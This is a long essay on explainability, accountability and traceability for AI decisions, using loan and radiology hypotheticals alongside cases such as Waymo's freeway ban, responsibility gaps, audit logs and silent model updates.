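Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard think some explanations don't help. If a doctor disagrees with a program's result, highlighting the part of the scan that most influenced it gives the doctor little reason to accept it.

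They defend interpretability as a way of helping patients, so they accept that the benefits of opaque systems may eventually justify using them. If trials showed that patients did better with System O, this argument would support using O, but Chan's objection would remain as long as doctors using O could not explain their diagnoses.

### Are people any easier to explain?

A common reply to all these arguments is that human decision-makers are opaque too. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard quote Zerilli and colleagues (2019), who observe that people are often mistaken about their own motives and invent reasons afterwards. A loan officer might sincerely blame Rosa's debts for a refusal that came from a dislike of her accent. If customers must accept this from people, demanding a full account of how a model works looks like a double standard.

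Lazar answers that institutions can explain decisions without knowing what went on in anyone's mind. They can say what procedure they followed, what evidence they used, what reasons they gave, and whether they treated similar cases alike. Vredenburgh applies the right to explanation to human bureaucracies as well as algorithms, so there is no double standard. Buijsman adds that even an imperfect explanation from a person gives others something to assess when they decide whether to agree.

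There are also reasons to ask more of algorithms than of people in some respects. Lazar points out that the head of a company whose software informs bail decisions can influence courts in many places at once, which no single official could do by ordinary means. Vredenburgh thinks explanations take fewer resources to produce for algorithms than for people, so the requirements for algorithms should be at least as strict.

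The reply is a good answer to the demand that Rosa's bank describe everything that happened inside its model, but it does not help a bank that gives her only an accuracy figure. A loan officer who refused to discuss her application and said, "I'm right 95% of the time," would also fall short of the standard we ordinarily hold people to.

### Publishing goals and performance

Another reply is that openness about the system could replace explanations. Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2021) call their version of this idea design publicity. Buijsman describes it as telling people what a system is for, how its designers turned that goal into technical specifications, and how well the system meets it. The information might include error rates, known biases and the results of human oversight, but not how the model works internally.

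Rosa's bank might announce that the model aims to reduce losses from default, that it learned from past customers' repayments, and that staff reverse 8% of the refusals people appeal. She could then object to the aim, compare the bank's error rates for different groups, and decide whether an appeal was worth the trouble. This would meet much of Lazar's demand, since his argument is also mainly about systems, but he would want to know who authorised the model too.

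Buijsman objects that a system can be acceptable as a whole and still make a mistake in a particular case. The bank's announcement would not reveal that the bank had counted a loan Rosa no longer owed. Giving her the data would expose that error, but it would not help if she accepted all the figures and thought the bank had drawn the wrong conclusion from them. She would need to know the bank's reasoning to challenge it.

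Explaining how a system works can sometimes explain its individual decisions too. In the Australian case, publishing the general method was enough to expose individual errors because the system used a simple formula that people could apply to their own income. A neural network usually has no such formula, so a description of its goal and performance leaves much more of each decision unexplained.

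### Justifying the decision instead

Muralidharan and Savulescu would replace transparency with an account of why a decision is correct, and they think the people affected should want this too. They imagine an opaque model that makes recommendations and a second model that produces an argument for each recommendation. The argument does not have to match how the first model reached it.

In one of their cases, a patient called Dave has late-stage cancer. Chemotherapy might give him a few more years, but it would take away his appetite and blister his mouth, and sharing food with his community is central to his life. The first model recommends palliative care, partly because of his ethnic group, which happens to correlate with factors relevant to the decision. Learning about this correlation would explain the recommendation to Dave's doctor but wouldn't show her that it was right. She would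 see what she had overlooked if she learned that Dave would no longer enjoy food.

Their approach works well for Dave because he and his doctor can check the argument against what he cares about. It works less well when the person affected and the decision-maker want different things. In another of their cases, a bank refuses a loan to Sam, a black man with a credit score of 680, and justifies the refusal by saying his score is below 720. The same model usually rejects similar white applicants only when their scores are around 660. Either threshold would be reasonable if the bank applied it to everybody, so Sam cannot detect the problem from his own refusal letter.

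Muralidharan and Savulescu reply that explaining how the model works would not reveal the bias either, and that the bank needs regular audits to check that its justifications are consistent. But an audit may come too late for Sam. Lazar suggests a quicker check, which is to run Sam's application again with only his race changed. This could miss some bias, because a model can infer race from other details, but a different result would give Sam evidence about his own case.

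An honest-looking justification could also hide the error in Rosa's file. Suppose the model rejected her because of the £900 repayment figure, but the second model's justification cited her short employment history. She would have no reason to check the repayment figure, even if correcting it would have got her the loan.

Muralidharan and Savulescu admit that a justification may give the wrong advice about how to change a model's output. They think this matters little, because a human banker makes the final decision and can overrule a recommendation without a good argument behind it. Their answer depends on the banker reviewing each case. If the bank sends refusals automatically, Sam could raise his score to 720 and still be turned down.

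## The view that someone must answer for the result

If the bank's explanation misled Sam, he would want somebody at the bank to admit it and look at his application again. Even an excellent record of accuracy is no substitute for that. Some philosophers conclude that accuracy makes it reasonable to rely on a system, but that trust also needs a person or organisation to answer for the result.

### Evidence and assurance

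The argument draws on the older question of why it is reasonable to believe what other people say. Suppose a friend who is nearly always right about such things says that a taco truck is open. On the evidence view, the listener should treat this like any other evidence and conclude that the truck is probably open. It is reasonable to believe the readings of a thermometer with a good record for the same reason.

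On the assurance view, a speaker who tells someone something does more than provide evidence. Moran (2005) argues in *Getting Told and Being Believed* that the speaker openly takes responsibility for the truth of what they say, and that this gives the listener a reason to believe it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* illustrates the difference between evidence and assurance with a fingerprint in a shop. The print is evidence that its owner was there, whether or not the owner meant to leave it, but an assurance has to be given intentionally.

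Hinchman (2005), in *Telling as Inviting to Trust*, compares telling to an invitation. If a woman tells a man that it is noon and he gives her word no weight, she may feel slighted because he has refused to trust her. She would have no such complaint about a bystander who overheard and took no notice. Accepting her word also lets the man hold her accountable for producing a reason if someone challenges him. Nickel, in *Assurance views of testimony*, describes this as passing the buck. Someone who has a friend's word that Shakespeare's diaries are not in the library can, if challenged, send the challenger to the friend instead of searching the catalogue.

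Critics object that none of this makes the statement more likely to be true. Suppose a stranger overhears the friend's remark about the taco truck. The friend has assured only the listener, but the stranger seems to have just as good a reason to believe the remark. One reply is that speakers who may have to justify themselves take more care, which makes them more reliable. That may be true, but on this account responsibility matters because it indicates accuracy, and a defender of the evidence view could agree.

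Hinchman has a better reply, which Nickel explains with an example. Henrik, who recently had food poisoning, wants to know whether some leftovers in the fridge are safe. A device that read Serena's mind could show him only that she believes they are safe by her own standards. If she answers him herself, she can take his stricter standards into account. Similarly, System O applies whatever threshold its maker chose, whereas a doctor might order a second scan before telling a particular patient that a shadow is harmless.

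### Can an AI system give its word?

The evidence view applies easily to an AI output because, on that view, only the track record matters. For the assurance view to apply, the system or somebody behind it must be able to take responsibility for that output.

Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, argue that language models cannot themselves answer for a result. To assert something, an entity must produce outputs whose function is to describe the world, and the people it deals with must be able to sanction it. Some models trained for correctness may meet the first condition, but they fail the second. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, explain that sanctioning on this account requires people to keep track of the speaker's credibility, the speaker to be sensitive to this, and a loss of credibility to be bad for the speaker. Butlin and Viebahn imagine a thermometer with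 a button for reporting wrong readings, which cleans and recalibrates itself after enough complaints. It responds to its reputation, but a bad reputation doesn't harm it, so it seems odd to say that anyone has punished it.

Williams and Bayne think this treats assertion too much as all-or-nothing. A toddler who answers "zoo!" when a parent asks about the day has only some of an adult speaker's abilities. They think chatbots are similarly in between, and call what they do proto-assertion. That seems a fair description of chatbots, but it does little to help someone who wants redress. System O, which only labels scans, is much closer to the thermometer than chatbots are.

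People can still learn things from AI. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) argues that AI systems can transmit knowledge even if they do so differently from a person who asserts something.

The system might also speak for someone else. Williams and Bayne discuss an example in which a father sends his eight-year-old daughter to buy flour, and he is responsible for the request she makes. They doubt that this works for general-purpose chatbots, because nobody has decided in advance to take responsibility for whatever the chatbot produces. It works better for a police department that uses software to issue traffic fines, and for the company that has agreed to answer for System T's errors.

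Even so, T's company differs from the friend who has seen the taco truck, because it has never looked at the patient's scan and can vouch for the diagnosis only on the basis of the system's record. Its guarantee is more like a warranty on a washing machine. It gives the patient someone to hold responsible if the diagnosis is wrong, but no new reason to believe the diagnosis, apart from the company's willingness to risk money on it. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* makes the related point that the commitments people take on in speaking hold between the particular people in the conversation. If so, a company's promise to answer for a chatbot differs from the commitment a human speaker would have made.

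A doctor who tells the patient O's result does give an assurance, and the patient can ask her to justify it. She can't pass the question on to O's maker, which has disclaimed responsibility.

### Relying on AI without trusting it

*In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) argues that people can rely on AI but cannot trust it. Ryan was responding to a group of experts advising the European Commission, who wanted both the technology itself and the organisations behind it to be trustworthy.

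According to Ryan, the main accounts of trust agree that the person who trusts has confidence in the other party, believes it is competent and is vulnerable to what it does. AI can meet these conditions. But Ryan says AI cannot show goodwill, because it feels nothing and cannot be moved by someone counting on it. Ryan also says it cannot honour a commitment, because it is not a suitable target for blame.

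AI can still meet the standard of the risk-assessment views, but Ryan thinks those views describe only reliance. He borrows the example of a sexist employer who treats women well only because he fears the legal penalties. The employer's staff can predict that he will treat women well, so they can rely on him, but few of them would call him trustworthy. Similarly, eBay's customers rely on its algorithms to show them suitable products, but any trust they have is in the company or the people who work there.

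The obvious reply is that trust in AI may be different from trust in people. *Keep Trusting* argues that the two share a conceptual core but that philosophers should distinguish between them. Durán and Pozzi describe another account, in which people trust a system when they give it discretion over a decision. People then have moral expectations about how the system will behave, but its designers have the duty to meet those expectations.

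Ryan also has a practical worry that calling AI trustworthy diverts responsibility from the people who make and use it. Whether the word has this effect is an empirical question. A building's owner can call a lift trustworthy and still sue the firm that maintains it. Ferrario (2025) finds it "somewhat disheartening" that philosophers are still debating reliance and trust in AI, and the answer matters little to the hospital. Ryan and the defenders of designers' duties agree that people must answer for what a system does, but the harder problem is whether anyone can fairly be held responsible.

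### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias introduced the idea of a responsibility gap in 2004. We normally hold people responsible for what a machine does when they can predict and control its behaviour. But a machine that learns may behave in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could have foreseen. Matthias argued that in such cases "nobody has enough control over the machine's actions" to take responsibility for them (quoted in Ryan).

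Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). Suppose an autonomous weapon deliberately kills soldiers who have surrendered. The programmers may have warned that it could make choices they would not predict, and the commanding officer did not choose the target. Punishing the weapon would be pointless, since it cannot suffer. Sparrow thinks a war can be fought justly only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it, so he concludes that armies should not use such weapons. His argument would apply even to a weapon that made fewer mistakes and committed fewer crimes than human soldiers.

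Ryan replies to Matthias that companies should not escape responsibility because a product behaved differently from its design. He thinks it is good if this makes them more cautious about what they release. This is a sensible rule for companies, but it doesn't quite answer Matthias, because it can be right to make a company pay for an accident and still be unfair to blame engineers who took every reasonable precaution.

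Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci separate these questions in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021). The table applies their distinctions to a hospital where System O has missed a tumour.

| Gap | What is missing | At the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone who deserves blame for the harm | The developers tested O carefully, and the doctor had no reason to doubt its result |
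| Moral accountability | Anyone who can explain their conduct to the people it affected | The doctor cannot tell the patient why the scan seemed clear |
| Public accountability | Public bodies that can explain their decisions to citizens | The hospital's board cannot tell an inquiry why missed tumours have become more common |
| Active responsibility | People who know it is their job to prevent harm and are able to do it | Each team assumes that another team is watching for errors |

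A hospital could have any of these problems without the others. Paying compensation would not tell the patient what went wrong, and appointing somebody to watch for errors would help future patients but would not settle who was to blame for the last error.

Other philosophers doubt that the gap is a serious problem. In *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* (2022), Peter Königs says that people who worry about it need to be clearer about when gaps occur and why they would be bad. He is unconvinced both by the fear that gaps would have harmful consequences and by Sparrow's argument about just war.

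In *The risks of autonomous machines* (2023), Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp deny that responsibility gaps exist. They argue that sometimes a machine causes harm though nobody has done anything wrong, so there is no blame to assign. In other cases, the blame belongs indirectly to designers, manufacturers or regulators. They think the real danger is a "control gap", in which a machine poses more risk than is morally acceptable.

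They are probably right about blame. A careful surgeon can lose a patient, and most people accept that this may be nobody's fault. Their alternative also gives accuracy a large role, because a system that makes fewer errors will usually pose less risk. But somebody still has to decide how much risk is acceptable, and patients can reasonably ask who decided. The problems in the other rows of the table can therefore remain even if the one in the first row never arises.

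### Answering for a system nobody understands

A company does not need an interpretable model to take responsibility for what the model does. Suppose O's maker changed its mind and offered £20,000 to every patient O misdiagnosed. With 500 errors among 10,000 patients, it would expect to pay £10 million, or £1,000 for each patient scanned. It could work this out from the error rate alone. The same promise would cost T's company £24 million, because T makes 1,200 errors. Wanting someone to be responsible is therefore not in itself a reason to prefer an interpretable system like T, and a company might find it cheaper to take responsibility for the opaque one.

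Some institutions already require a person to answer for what an AI system produces. HIIG, an internet research institute in Berlin, describes how the maintainers of a widely used software library rejected code from an AI agent called MJ Rathbun. Every contribution needed a human contact who could take responsibility for the changes, and the agent had none, but the rule did not require anyone to explain how the agent worked. Some legislators have taken the same approach to liability. DLA Piper (2026) reports that California bars defendants from arguing that an AI system "autonomously caused the harm".

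Someone who can pay for an error may still be unable to explain it. If a patient asked O's maker why it had vouched for a wrong diagnosis, the maker could point to the 95% record but could not say what had caused the error on that scan. On Hinchman's account, citing this record might count as giving a reason, since the record did make the diagnosis likely. But the patient still would not know whether the next scan would go wrong in the same way.

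### Blame in the wrong place

It is easy to name someone as responsible for harm they could not have prevented. Madeleine Clare Elish calls such people "moral crumple zones" in a 2019 paper of that name. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In an automated system, the nearest person may absorb the blame, which protects the technology and its makers.

One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice blocked the sensors that measured the plane's speed, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots suddenly had to fly by hand, with confusing information and little practice at manual flying in those conditions. They made serious mistakes in a situation that the airline and the aircraft's designers had helped to create.

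A 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, raises the same problem. An Uber test car in self-driving mode hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she wheeled a bicycle across a road. Investigators found that the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone. They also criticised Uber's supervision of its drivers and found that the car's built-in emergency braking was off in self-driving mode. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, but Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She was at fault, but she was the only person whose job was to stay alert for hours while a machine did nearly all the driving.

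A hospital could put a radiologist in the same position. Suppose she has to approve 100 of O's diagnoses an hour, which gives her 36 seconds for each. O gives no reasons, and about five of the diagnoses will be wrong. Patients would know from her signature whom to complain about, but she would have little chance of finding the wrong ones.

Babushkina, a philosopher at the University of Twente, expects more of people who use AI to make decisions. Her example is someone deciding whether to adopt an animal they cannot see, relying on a system that tells dogs from wolves. The system has a high success rate, but only because every wolf in its training pictures stood in snow. Babushkina argues that a responsible person must ask what reason the output gives them to believe anything, and that using AI is not like having a gun to one's head. This is a reasonable demand on a person choosing a pet,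 who can ask for more information or refuse to decide. The radiologist, with 36 seconds per scan, can do neither, so whoever set that pace bears more of the responsibility.

Procedures can also leave no one responsible for a decision. Dan Davies calls the arrangements that cause this "accountability sinks" in *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024). One of his examples is from 1999, when 440 squirrels arrived at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport without the right import papers. Airline staff put them through an industrial shredder, following instructions from a government department. The officials who had written the policy were not there to see the squirrels. Davies argues that people can be accountable for a decision only to the extent that they can change it, and that an accountability sink separates the person who hears the complaint from anyone with that power.

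An organisation can easily use an AI system to avoid answering for a decision. A clerk at Rosa's bank could say that the model had refused her loan. The model's supplier could say that the bank chose the cut-off score, and the bank could say that it had followed its lending policy. Unlike in Matthias's cases, many people here may deserve blame, but the bank has arranged things so that Rosa cannot reach them. Schneier on Security's *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (2026) warns that firms would have a reason to replace doctors and lawyers with AI if doing so excused them from answering for mistakes.

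Davies's test is useful for checking whether a party is responsible in more than name. To pass it, the responsible party would have to be someone who can reopen the case for Rosa, and would have to include someone who can withdraw System O for the hospital's patients.

### Waymo's cars and the California freeways

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, runs driverless taxis in several American cities. Fortune (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, reported the company's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. According to that analysis, the taxis had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than comparable human drivers would have had over the same distance.

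On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that three of the cars had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101. Another appeared to try to get past a traffic break, in which highway patrol officers slow or stop the vehicles behind them. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports Waymo's statement that nobody was hurt on Highway 101 and no cars collided. Waymo also paused its freeway rides in other states.

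Someone who judges systems only by their record could still support the ban. Waymo's figure covers all kinds of road and counts only crashes with injuries, so it leaves out a car that drives among road workers without hitting anyone, even if the next one might kill somebody. The cars had also failed before in the narrow set of cases that involve construction zones. According to KQED, similar incidents in May had led to restrictions and corrective measures, but the cars drove into construction zones again.

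The ban could also cause injuries if passengers switch to human drivers who crash more often. Determining whether the ban makes people safer overall would require crash rates for freeways alone and an estimate of the danger to road workers.

The department's ban makes Waymo answer for particular failures, despite the company's millions of uneventful miles. KQED reports that the restriction will last until Waymo shows it has taken effective corrective action. The department could impose this condition without understanding how the software decides where to drive. It was also reasonable to restrict the whole fleet. One human driver ignoring a road closure is little evidence that others will, but Waymo's cars run on shared software, so a fault in one is likely to be present in many.

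Laws on traffic tickets have been slower to adapt. In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped an empty Waymo after it made an illegal U-turn. They could not write a ticket because there was no driver, so they told the company. Since July 2026, California law has let officers issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer, which must pass it on to the Department of Motor Vehicles. These notices give the department a list of violations to ask the company about, but they are not themselves fines. Texas treats the company behind the driving system as the operator for traffic offences, so police can ticket it directly. Neither state holds a passenger in the back seat responsible for the car's driving.

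## The view that a result must be traceable to its causes and its makers

A police officer who issues one of California's notices can write down what the car did, but cannot tell which version of the software was driving, what the sensors had picked up, or who had decided that this version was ready for the road. Some people think nobody can properly answer for a result without records of such things. They too want accountability, and value traceability mainly as a way to get it. System O's maker could pay £20,000 for every misdiagnosis and still never find out what had gone wrong or how to stop it happening again.

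### Records without an interpretable model

Kroll (2018), in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, argues that no system is wholly inscrutable, even if nobody can follow the calculations inside it. Somebody chose what the system was for and decided it was good enough to use, and other people can ask why. Kroll calls it malpractice if the developers had no reasons because they simply ran a learning program on whatever data they had.

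Kroll, a computer scientist, wants companies to record their assumptions, design choices and reasons for thinking a system is adequate, instead of explaining each output. Suppose a credit model has learned that well-dressed borrowers tend to repay. Nice clothes may go with a good income, but they don't make anyone creditworthy. A reviewer who checked the design could reject the model before it denied anyone a loan.

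Kroll therefore disagrees with defenders of a right to explanation. Kroll thinks an explanation of one decision can be a "just-so" story that makes a bad model seem credible, and that it reveals little about how the model treats whole groups. But a record of how the bank designed its model would not have helped Rosa, whose problem was a car loan she had already paid off. She needed the record of her own inputs. Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, want records that let people review both single decisions and the whole process. They draw on administrative law, which governs how courts review officials' decisions.

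Kroll's later paper, *Outlining Traceability*, turns the argument into the principle that records must show how a system worked, how people made it and for what purpose. Together, the records must explain why the system behaves as it does. Kroll derives requirements for software from AI principles and policy documents around the world, and finds that the available tools fall short of them. A talk from the year before, *A Path towards Trustworthy and Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (Kroll, 2020), gives a rough idea of the evidence involved, listing specifications, tests and acceptance criteria from development; inputs, outputs and logs from operation; and performance measures and monitoring after release.

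*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* cites a proposal that records of who approved a system's deployment, and which risks they chose to waive, should count as evidence. It finds that general calls for traceability have outpaced the development of logs that can hold such records and reveal tampering.

### Following data between organisations

A company's records usually cover only its own system. Singh, Cobbe and Norval (2019), in *Decision Provenance*, point out that many decisions come out of a chain of systems with different owners. For example, a sensor may feed a model that writes its predictions to a database, and another company's program may use those predictions as input for a second model. If the sensor is faulty, the damage may appear several steps later, where nobody has reason to suspect a sensor.

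Decision provenance means recording what went into a decision, what kind of decision it was and what followed from it, along with the organisations that handled the data. Singh and colleagues compare it to the way manufacturers track parts through their suppliers. Investigators can use the records to find where a failure occurred before examining that part of the process in detail. A company can also use them to prove that it was not at fault.

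The records can also prevent errors. If live data come from a source unlike the training data, software can block them. A hospital with a new scanner could withhold its images from System T until somebody had tested T on them. All this depends on every organisation in the chain keeping compatible records and sharing them, and the organisation at fault has the least reason to share.

### Tracing one missed tumour

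Suppose System T reported a patient's lung scan as clear, and eight months later her doctors found a tumour. T consists of a general-purpose model that follows written instructions and a separate program that the model uses to measure shadows. Investigators work through the records in order.

| Record | What it shows | What nobody can settle without it |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The scan is hers, is complete and came from a scanner the hospital had just installed | Whether T analysed the right image |
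| System version | Version 4.2 analysed the scan on 10 March | Which software to examine for the fault |
| Instructions | T should ignore shadows under 6 millimetres | Whether T departed from its instructions or followed bad ones |
| Tools | The measuring program, updated on 3 March, returned 5 millimetres; a radiologist measures 8 | Whether the model failed or a program it relied on |
| Test evidence | T's maker tested version 4.2 with the old measuring program | Whether anyone had grounds to expect this combination to work |
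| Approval | The hospital's head of imaging approved the update after reading the old test report | Who let the change through, and what they knew |
| Responsible party | The contract makes T's maker answer for every program it supplies | Who owes the patient an explanation and a remedy |

The investigators suspect the measuring program, so they rerun the same scan with the old one. It returns 8 millimetres, and T reports a possible tumour. They have found the cause by changing one thing and checking whether the result changed, without looking inside the neural network. *Towards a Unified Model of Accountability Infrastructures* (2016) describes earlier work that applied this kind of reasoning to faults in embedded systems, the computers built into other machines.

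The method fails if the investigators cannot recreate the original conditions. Without the version record, they might test a later release in which the maker has already fixed the fault, and conclude that nothing was wrong. Some models give different answers to the same input. For these, *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for assessing AI applications, asks developers to store the model's intermediate values where traceability requires it, or to justify leaving them out.

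### When the records justify a release

In this example every record exists, but the head of imaging should not have approved the update. In Azarang's terms, the hospital could trace the update but not justify it. Azarang separates both from provenance, which is only about where something came from. Of the three checks, only the one for justifiability can show that the hospital should not go ahead.

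Azarang sets four conditions for moving an AI system from testing into use:

- Artifact continuity: the software package in use is exactly the one that the testers evaluated.
- Behavioural continuity: everything else that affects the system's behaviour is also the same, including the model version, instructions, tools, settings and any data it looks up.
- Evidence continuity: the test results came from this configuration and not from an earlier one.
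- Authority continuity: someone entitled to approve this configuration did so, and in the right order relative to the evidence.

The hospital's update broke behavioural continuity because it changed the measuring program, and it broke evidence continuity because the test report covered only the old program. One could see this gap in the evidence without judging how dangerous the change was.

Checking these conditions requires a way to tell whether two configurations are the same. A name such as "version 4.2" works only if people remember to change it whenever they change the files. A content-based identifier, called a hash or digest, is a string of characters that a program calculates from the files themselves. Changing the 6 in T's instructions to a 7 would produce a completely different string. If the test report and the running system have the same string, the report almost certainly describes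 the files the system is running, though the match is not evidence that the files are any good.

Some differences are harmless, such as the label that marks a system as a test copy. If the check counted these, every release would fail, so Azarang requires people to decide in advance which parts must match and which may vary.

### What platforms and projects record

In August 2026, Azarang surveyed the documentation of 47 platforms, 20 for building and releasing software and 27 for running AI models and agents. None recorded a content-based identifier for the full configuration by default. Sixteen of the 27 AI platforms kept fixed versions of most or all of the configuration, but identified them by number or name. On Vercel, for example, a deployment can stay fixed while a team's routing rule changes which model responds.

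Approvals were easier to trace on ordinary software platforms than on AI platforms. By default, 13 of the 20 software platforms recorded who had approved a release and when, compared with 8 of the 27 AI platforms.

Azarang also checked whether projects could prove that their release process worked as promised. The study covered 30 public code repositories on GitHub, 15 of which Azarang chose because they used tools for linking a released file to its origin. Of those 15, five had published records that proved the link and two did not. Azarang could not judge the other eight, in seven cases because the release page contained only source code and none of the finished files the link was supposed to cover. Those files may have had good records on other sites, which Azarang did not check.

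The repositories show how far ordinary software projects meet their stated commitments about files, and the platform survey shows what companies state in their documentation about AI configurations. Neither result measures how often an AI system in use differs from the one its makers tested.

This paper also has a single author, Azarang, who used AI to grade every platform and repository twice, the second time without access to the first grading. The two rounds agreed on what could be proved from the published records for only 19 of the 30 repositories, though the same five repositories counted as successes in both. A rule Azarang added afterwards moved nine repositories into the "impossible to judge" group. The main finding about platforms, that none has the identifier by default, is firmer because the second round independently produced the same result and anyone can refute it by pointing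 to a platform that does.

### Models that change behind the same name

A hospital that rents a model over the internet depends on the provider's records. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examines nine companies that offer their own models this way and seven that host other companies' models. It defines a silent update as a change that materially affects what users get and is not publicly disclosed. The change might be a new model, a new safety filter, or an edit to the hidden instructions.

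Seven of the nine providers published numerical results from safety tests, but none of them gave outsiders a way to confirm that the system they were using was the one tested. For example, OpenAI's report on GPT-5 gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main" but does not link these names to the dated versions customers can select, such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07". Anthropic came closest by naming the fixed version it had tested, but some of its figures were the highest across several internal versions.

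DeepSeek used the name "deepseek-chat" for ten releases over nineteen months. It listed the releases publicly, but a hospital that had logged only the model's name would not be able to tell from its log which release had analysed a scan. Models with the same name can also behave differently on different hosts. For example, Microsoft's Azure service applies a content filter to OpenAI's models that OpenAI's own service does not.

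Outsiders could try to detect changes by running their own tests, but the terms of service may prohibit this. Cohere banned benchmarking outright, and five other providers had clauses against competing products that could plausibly cover benchmarking.

Abraham and Bucknall measured what providers disclose, so their results do not show how often providers secretly change their systems. Providers may also keep excellent records internally. One person did the scoring, and a co-author checked the evidence. The study still weakens the excuse that better records are technically impossible. Replicate, one of the hosts, already gives each model version a content-based identifier and keeps old versions available, so a tester who notes the identifier can return to the same version later.

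Disclosing a change would not show how much it matters. Abraham and Bucknall suggest that a large shift in what the system can do or refuses to do should require new safety tests, while a change to a component such as a filter should only have to be logged and disclosed.

*High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) asks when an updated system is still the same one. In one example, a hospital uses AI to decide which emergency patients to treat first. After an outbreak changes the mix of patients, the provider retrains the system overnight for about a month and adds new fairness limits, and the hospital's engineers make their own changes. Accuracy stays stable and the provider insists nothing important has changed, but many clinicians want a full reassessment.

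Ferrario considers a system the same only if it has the same function, must meet the same requirements and meets them to the same degree. He applies similar criteria to two systems running at the same time. This matters here because the provider has sold the system to twelve institutions, and evidence from one may not hold for another. Ferrario's criteria are more useful than a content-based identifier for deciding whether old test results still apply, since the identifier changes even when someone corrects a spelling mistake. Taken literally, though, they would also make a system count as new whenever its accuracy improved. The hospital could sensibly use the identifier to detect a change and Ferrario's criteria to decide how to respond.

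### Thirteen dead ends at X

The social network X, formerly Twitter, has published much of the code that chooses which posts people see. Bekavac and Mayer (2026) used it to find out how far an outsider can trace a recommendation. Because the release contains about 615,000 lines, they started from the finished list of posts and followed each decision back to whatever produced it.

They illustrate the result with a reply by a paying subscriber, which the system is considering for someone who does not follow the author. The code shows that the reply must be less than 48 hours old. The system multiplies the reply's score by 0.75 because the reader does not follow the author, and by 0.75 again because it is a reply, which leaves 0.5625 of the original score. But X can change both multipliers while the system is running. The code calculates the original score as a weighted sum of predictions about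 15 ways the reader might respond, such as liking the post. The model that makes these predictions is not in the release, and the published weights are all zero, so the real ones must be somewhere else.

Bekavac and Mayer found 13 places where working code depends on something X has not released. One example is the definitions of the labels that Grok, X's language model, can attach to posts. The code shows that a filter can remove a post labelled "spam", but not what makes Grok apply the label. The model also takes the author's paid subscription into account, but the release does not reveal how much a subscription helps a post to spread.

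The published code could also mislead people. In 2023 the system multiplied the scores of paying authors' posts by 4 for their followers and by 2 for everyone else. Bekavac and Mayer found that these boosts are gone or sit in code that no longer runs. They also found 36 references, left over from the older system, to settings that the current code does not define. An auditor who read the files without checking which ones still ran could accuse X of something it had stopped doing. Even a careful auditor has to trust that X runs the code it published.

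### When a complete log explains nothing

Suppose the measuring program had worked and returned 8 millimetres, but T's model had mistaken the tumour for a blood vessel. Suppose also that the version, instructions, tests and approval were in order. The trace would end at the model, so the patient would know who was responsible and that they had been careful, but not why T had missed her tumour.

Kroll would reply that careful validation matters more than explaining the mechanism. This is reasonable if the question is whether T's maker behaved responsibly, but it does not give the patient's doctor the explanation that Chan thinks patients are owed.

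Records of many cases can sometimes help when a single record cannot. If the hospital had kept the inputs from 40 missed tumours, its radiologists might notice that 30 of them lay next to the heart. They still would not know how the model had gone wrong, but they could check that area themselves and ask the maker to retrain the model. A hospital using System O could do the same if it stored its scans and results, although it would not know whether all 40 errors came from the same version.

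### Records that leave things out

People decide what goes into a log, and some of them have reasons to leave things out. For *Accountability Capture* (2025), Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues surveyed 100 people who build, manage or use algorithmic systems at work. Twenty-three said employees had tried to resist or evade record-keeping. One reported that people had made "mass changes" to information to meet their performance targets, then changed it back after the audit. Sixteen per cent said their organisations had found problems in their records, such as missing details.

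These are self-reports from an online panel, mostly from people with five years' experience or less, so they show that evasion happens but not how common it is in hospitals or AI companies. But of the 58 respondents who said record-keeping had changed their organisation, 50 thought the changes were positive, and one said colleagues had become more serious about documenting what was relevant.

Better technology can prevent some of the cheating. *Personal Data and the Internet of Things* (2019) draws on security research to argue that a recording system must capture every event, record it faithfully and come with a statement of which attacks it can withstand. Otherwise an attacker may hide an event or make someone else appear responsible. Each log entry can also include an identifier computed from the content of the entry before it, so anyone who alters an old entry breaks its link to the next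 one. A log like this would have exposed the employees who changed their figures and then changed them back.

It would not expose a doctor who clicked "reviewed" without looking at the scan, because the false entry would be there from the start. To catch that, the hospital would need other evidence, such as how long the image was open on the doctor's screen.

### Privacy and trade secrets

That evidence would also let managers watch how long the doctor spent on everything else. Patients would lose some privacy too, because a log that lets investigators repeat a diagnosis must give them access to the scan. In the survey by Chappidi and colleagues, ten respondents named privacy and consent as barriers to automatic records, but only 18% of the sample agreed that later reuse of the data was a concern.

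A more worrying example is X, whose code can label posts as politically left, right or neutral and count how many of each it has served to a particular user. Bekavac and Mayer found no sign that the label affects ranking, and the logging is off by default. If X turned it on, a record meant for measuring the system would also be evidence of what political material each person was reading.

Organisations can reduce these risks by recording less. The hospital already has the scan in the patient's medical file, so T's log could hold only a content-based identifier, which is enough to prove what image T analysed without storing a second copy. The hospital could also limit who may link the log to the file, and delete the log after a fixed period. But a log deleted after a few months would be no use to the patient whose tumour was found eight months later, and some cancers take years to appear.

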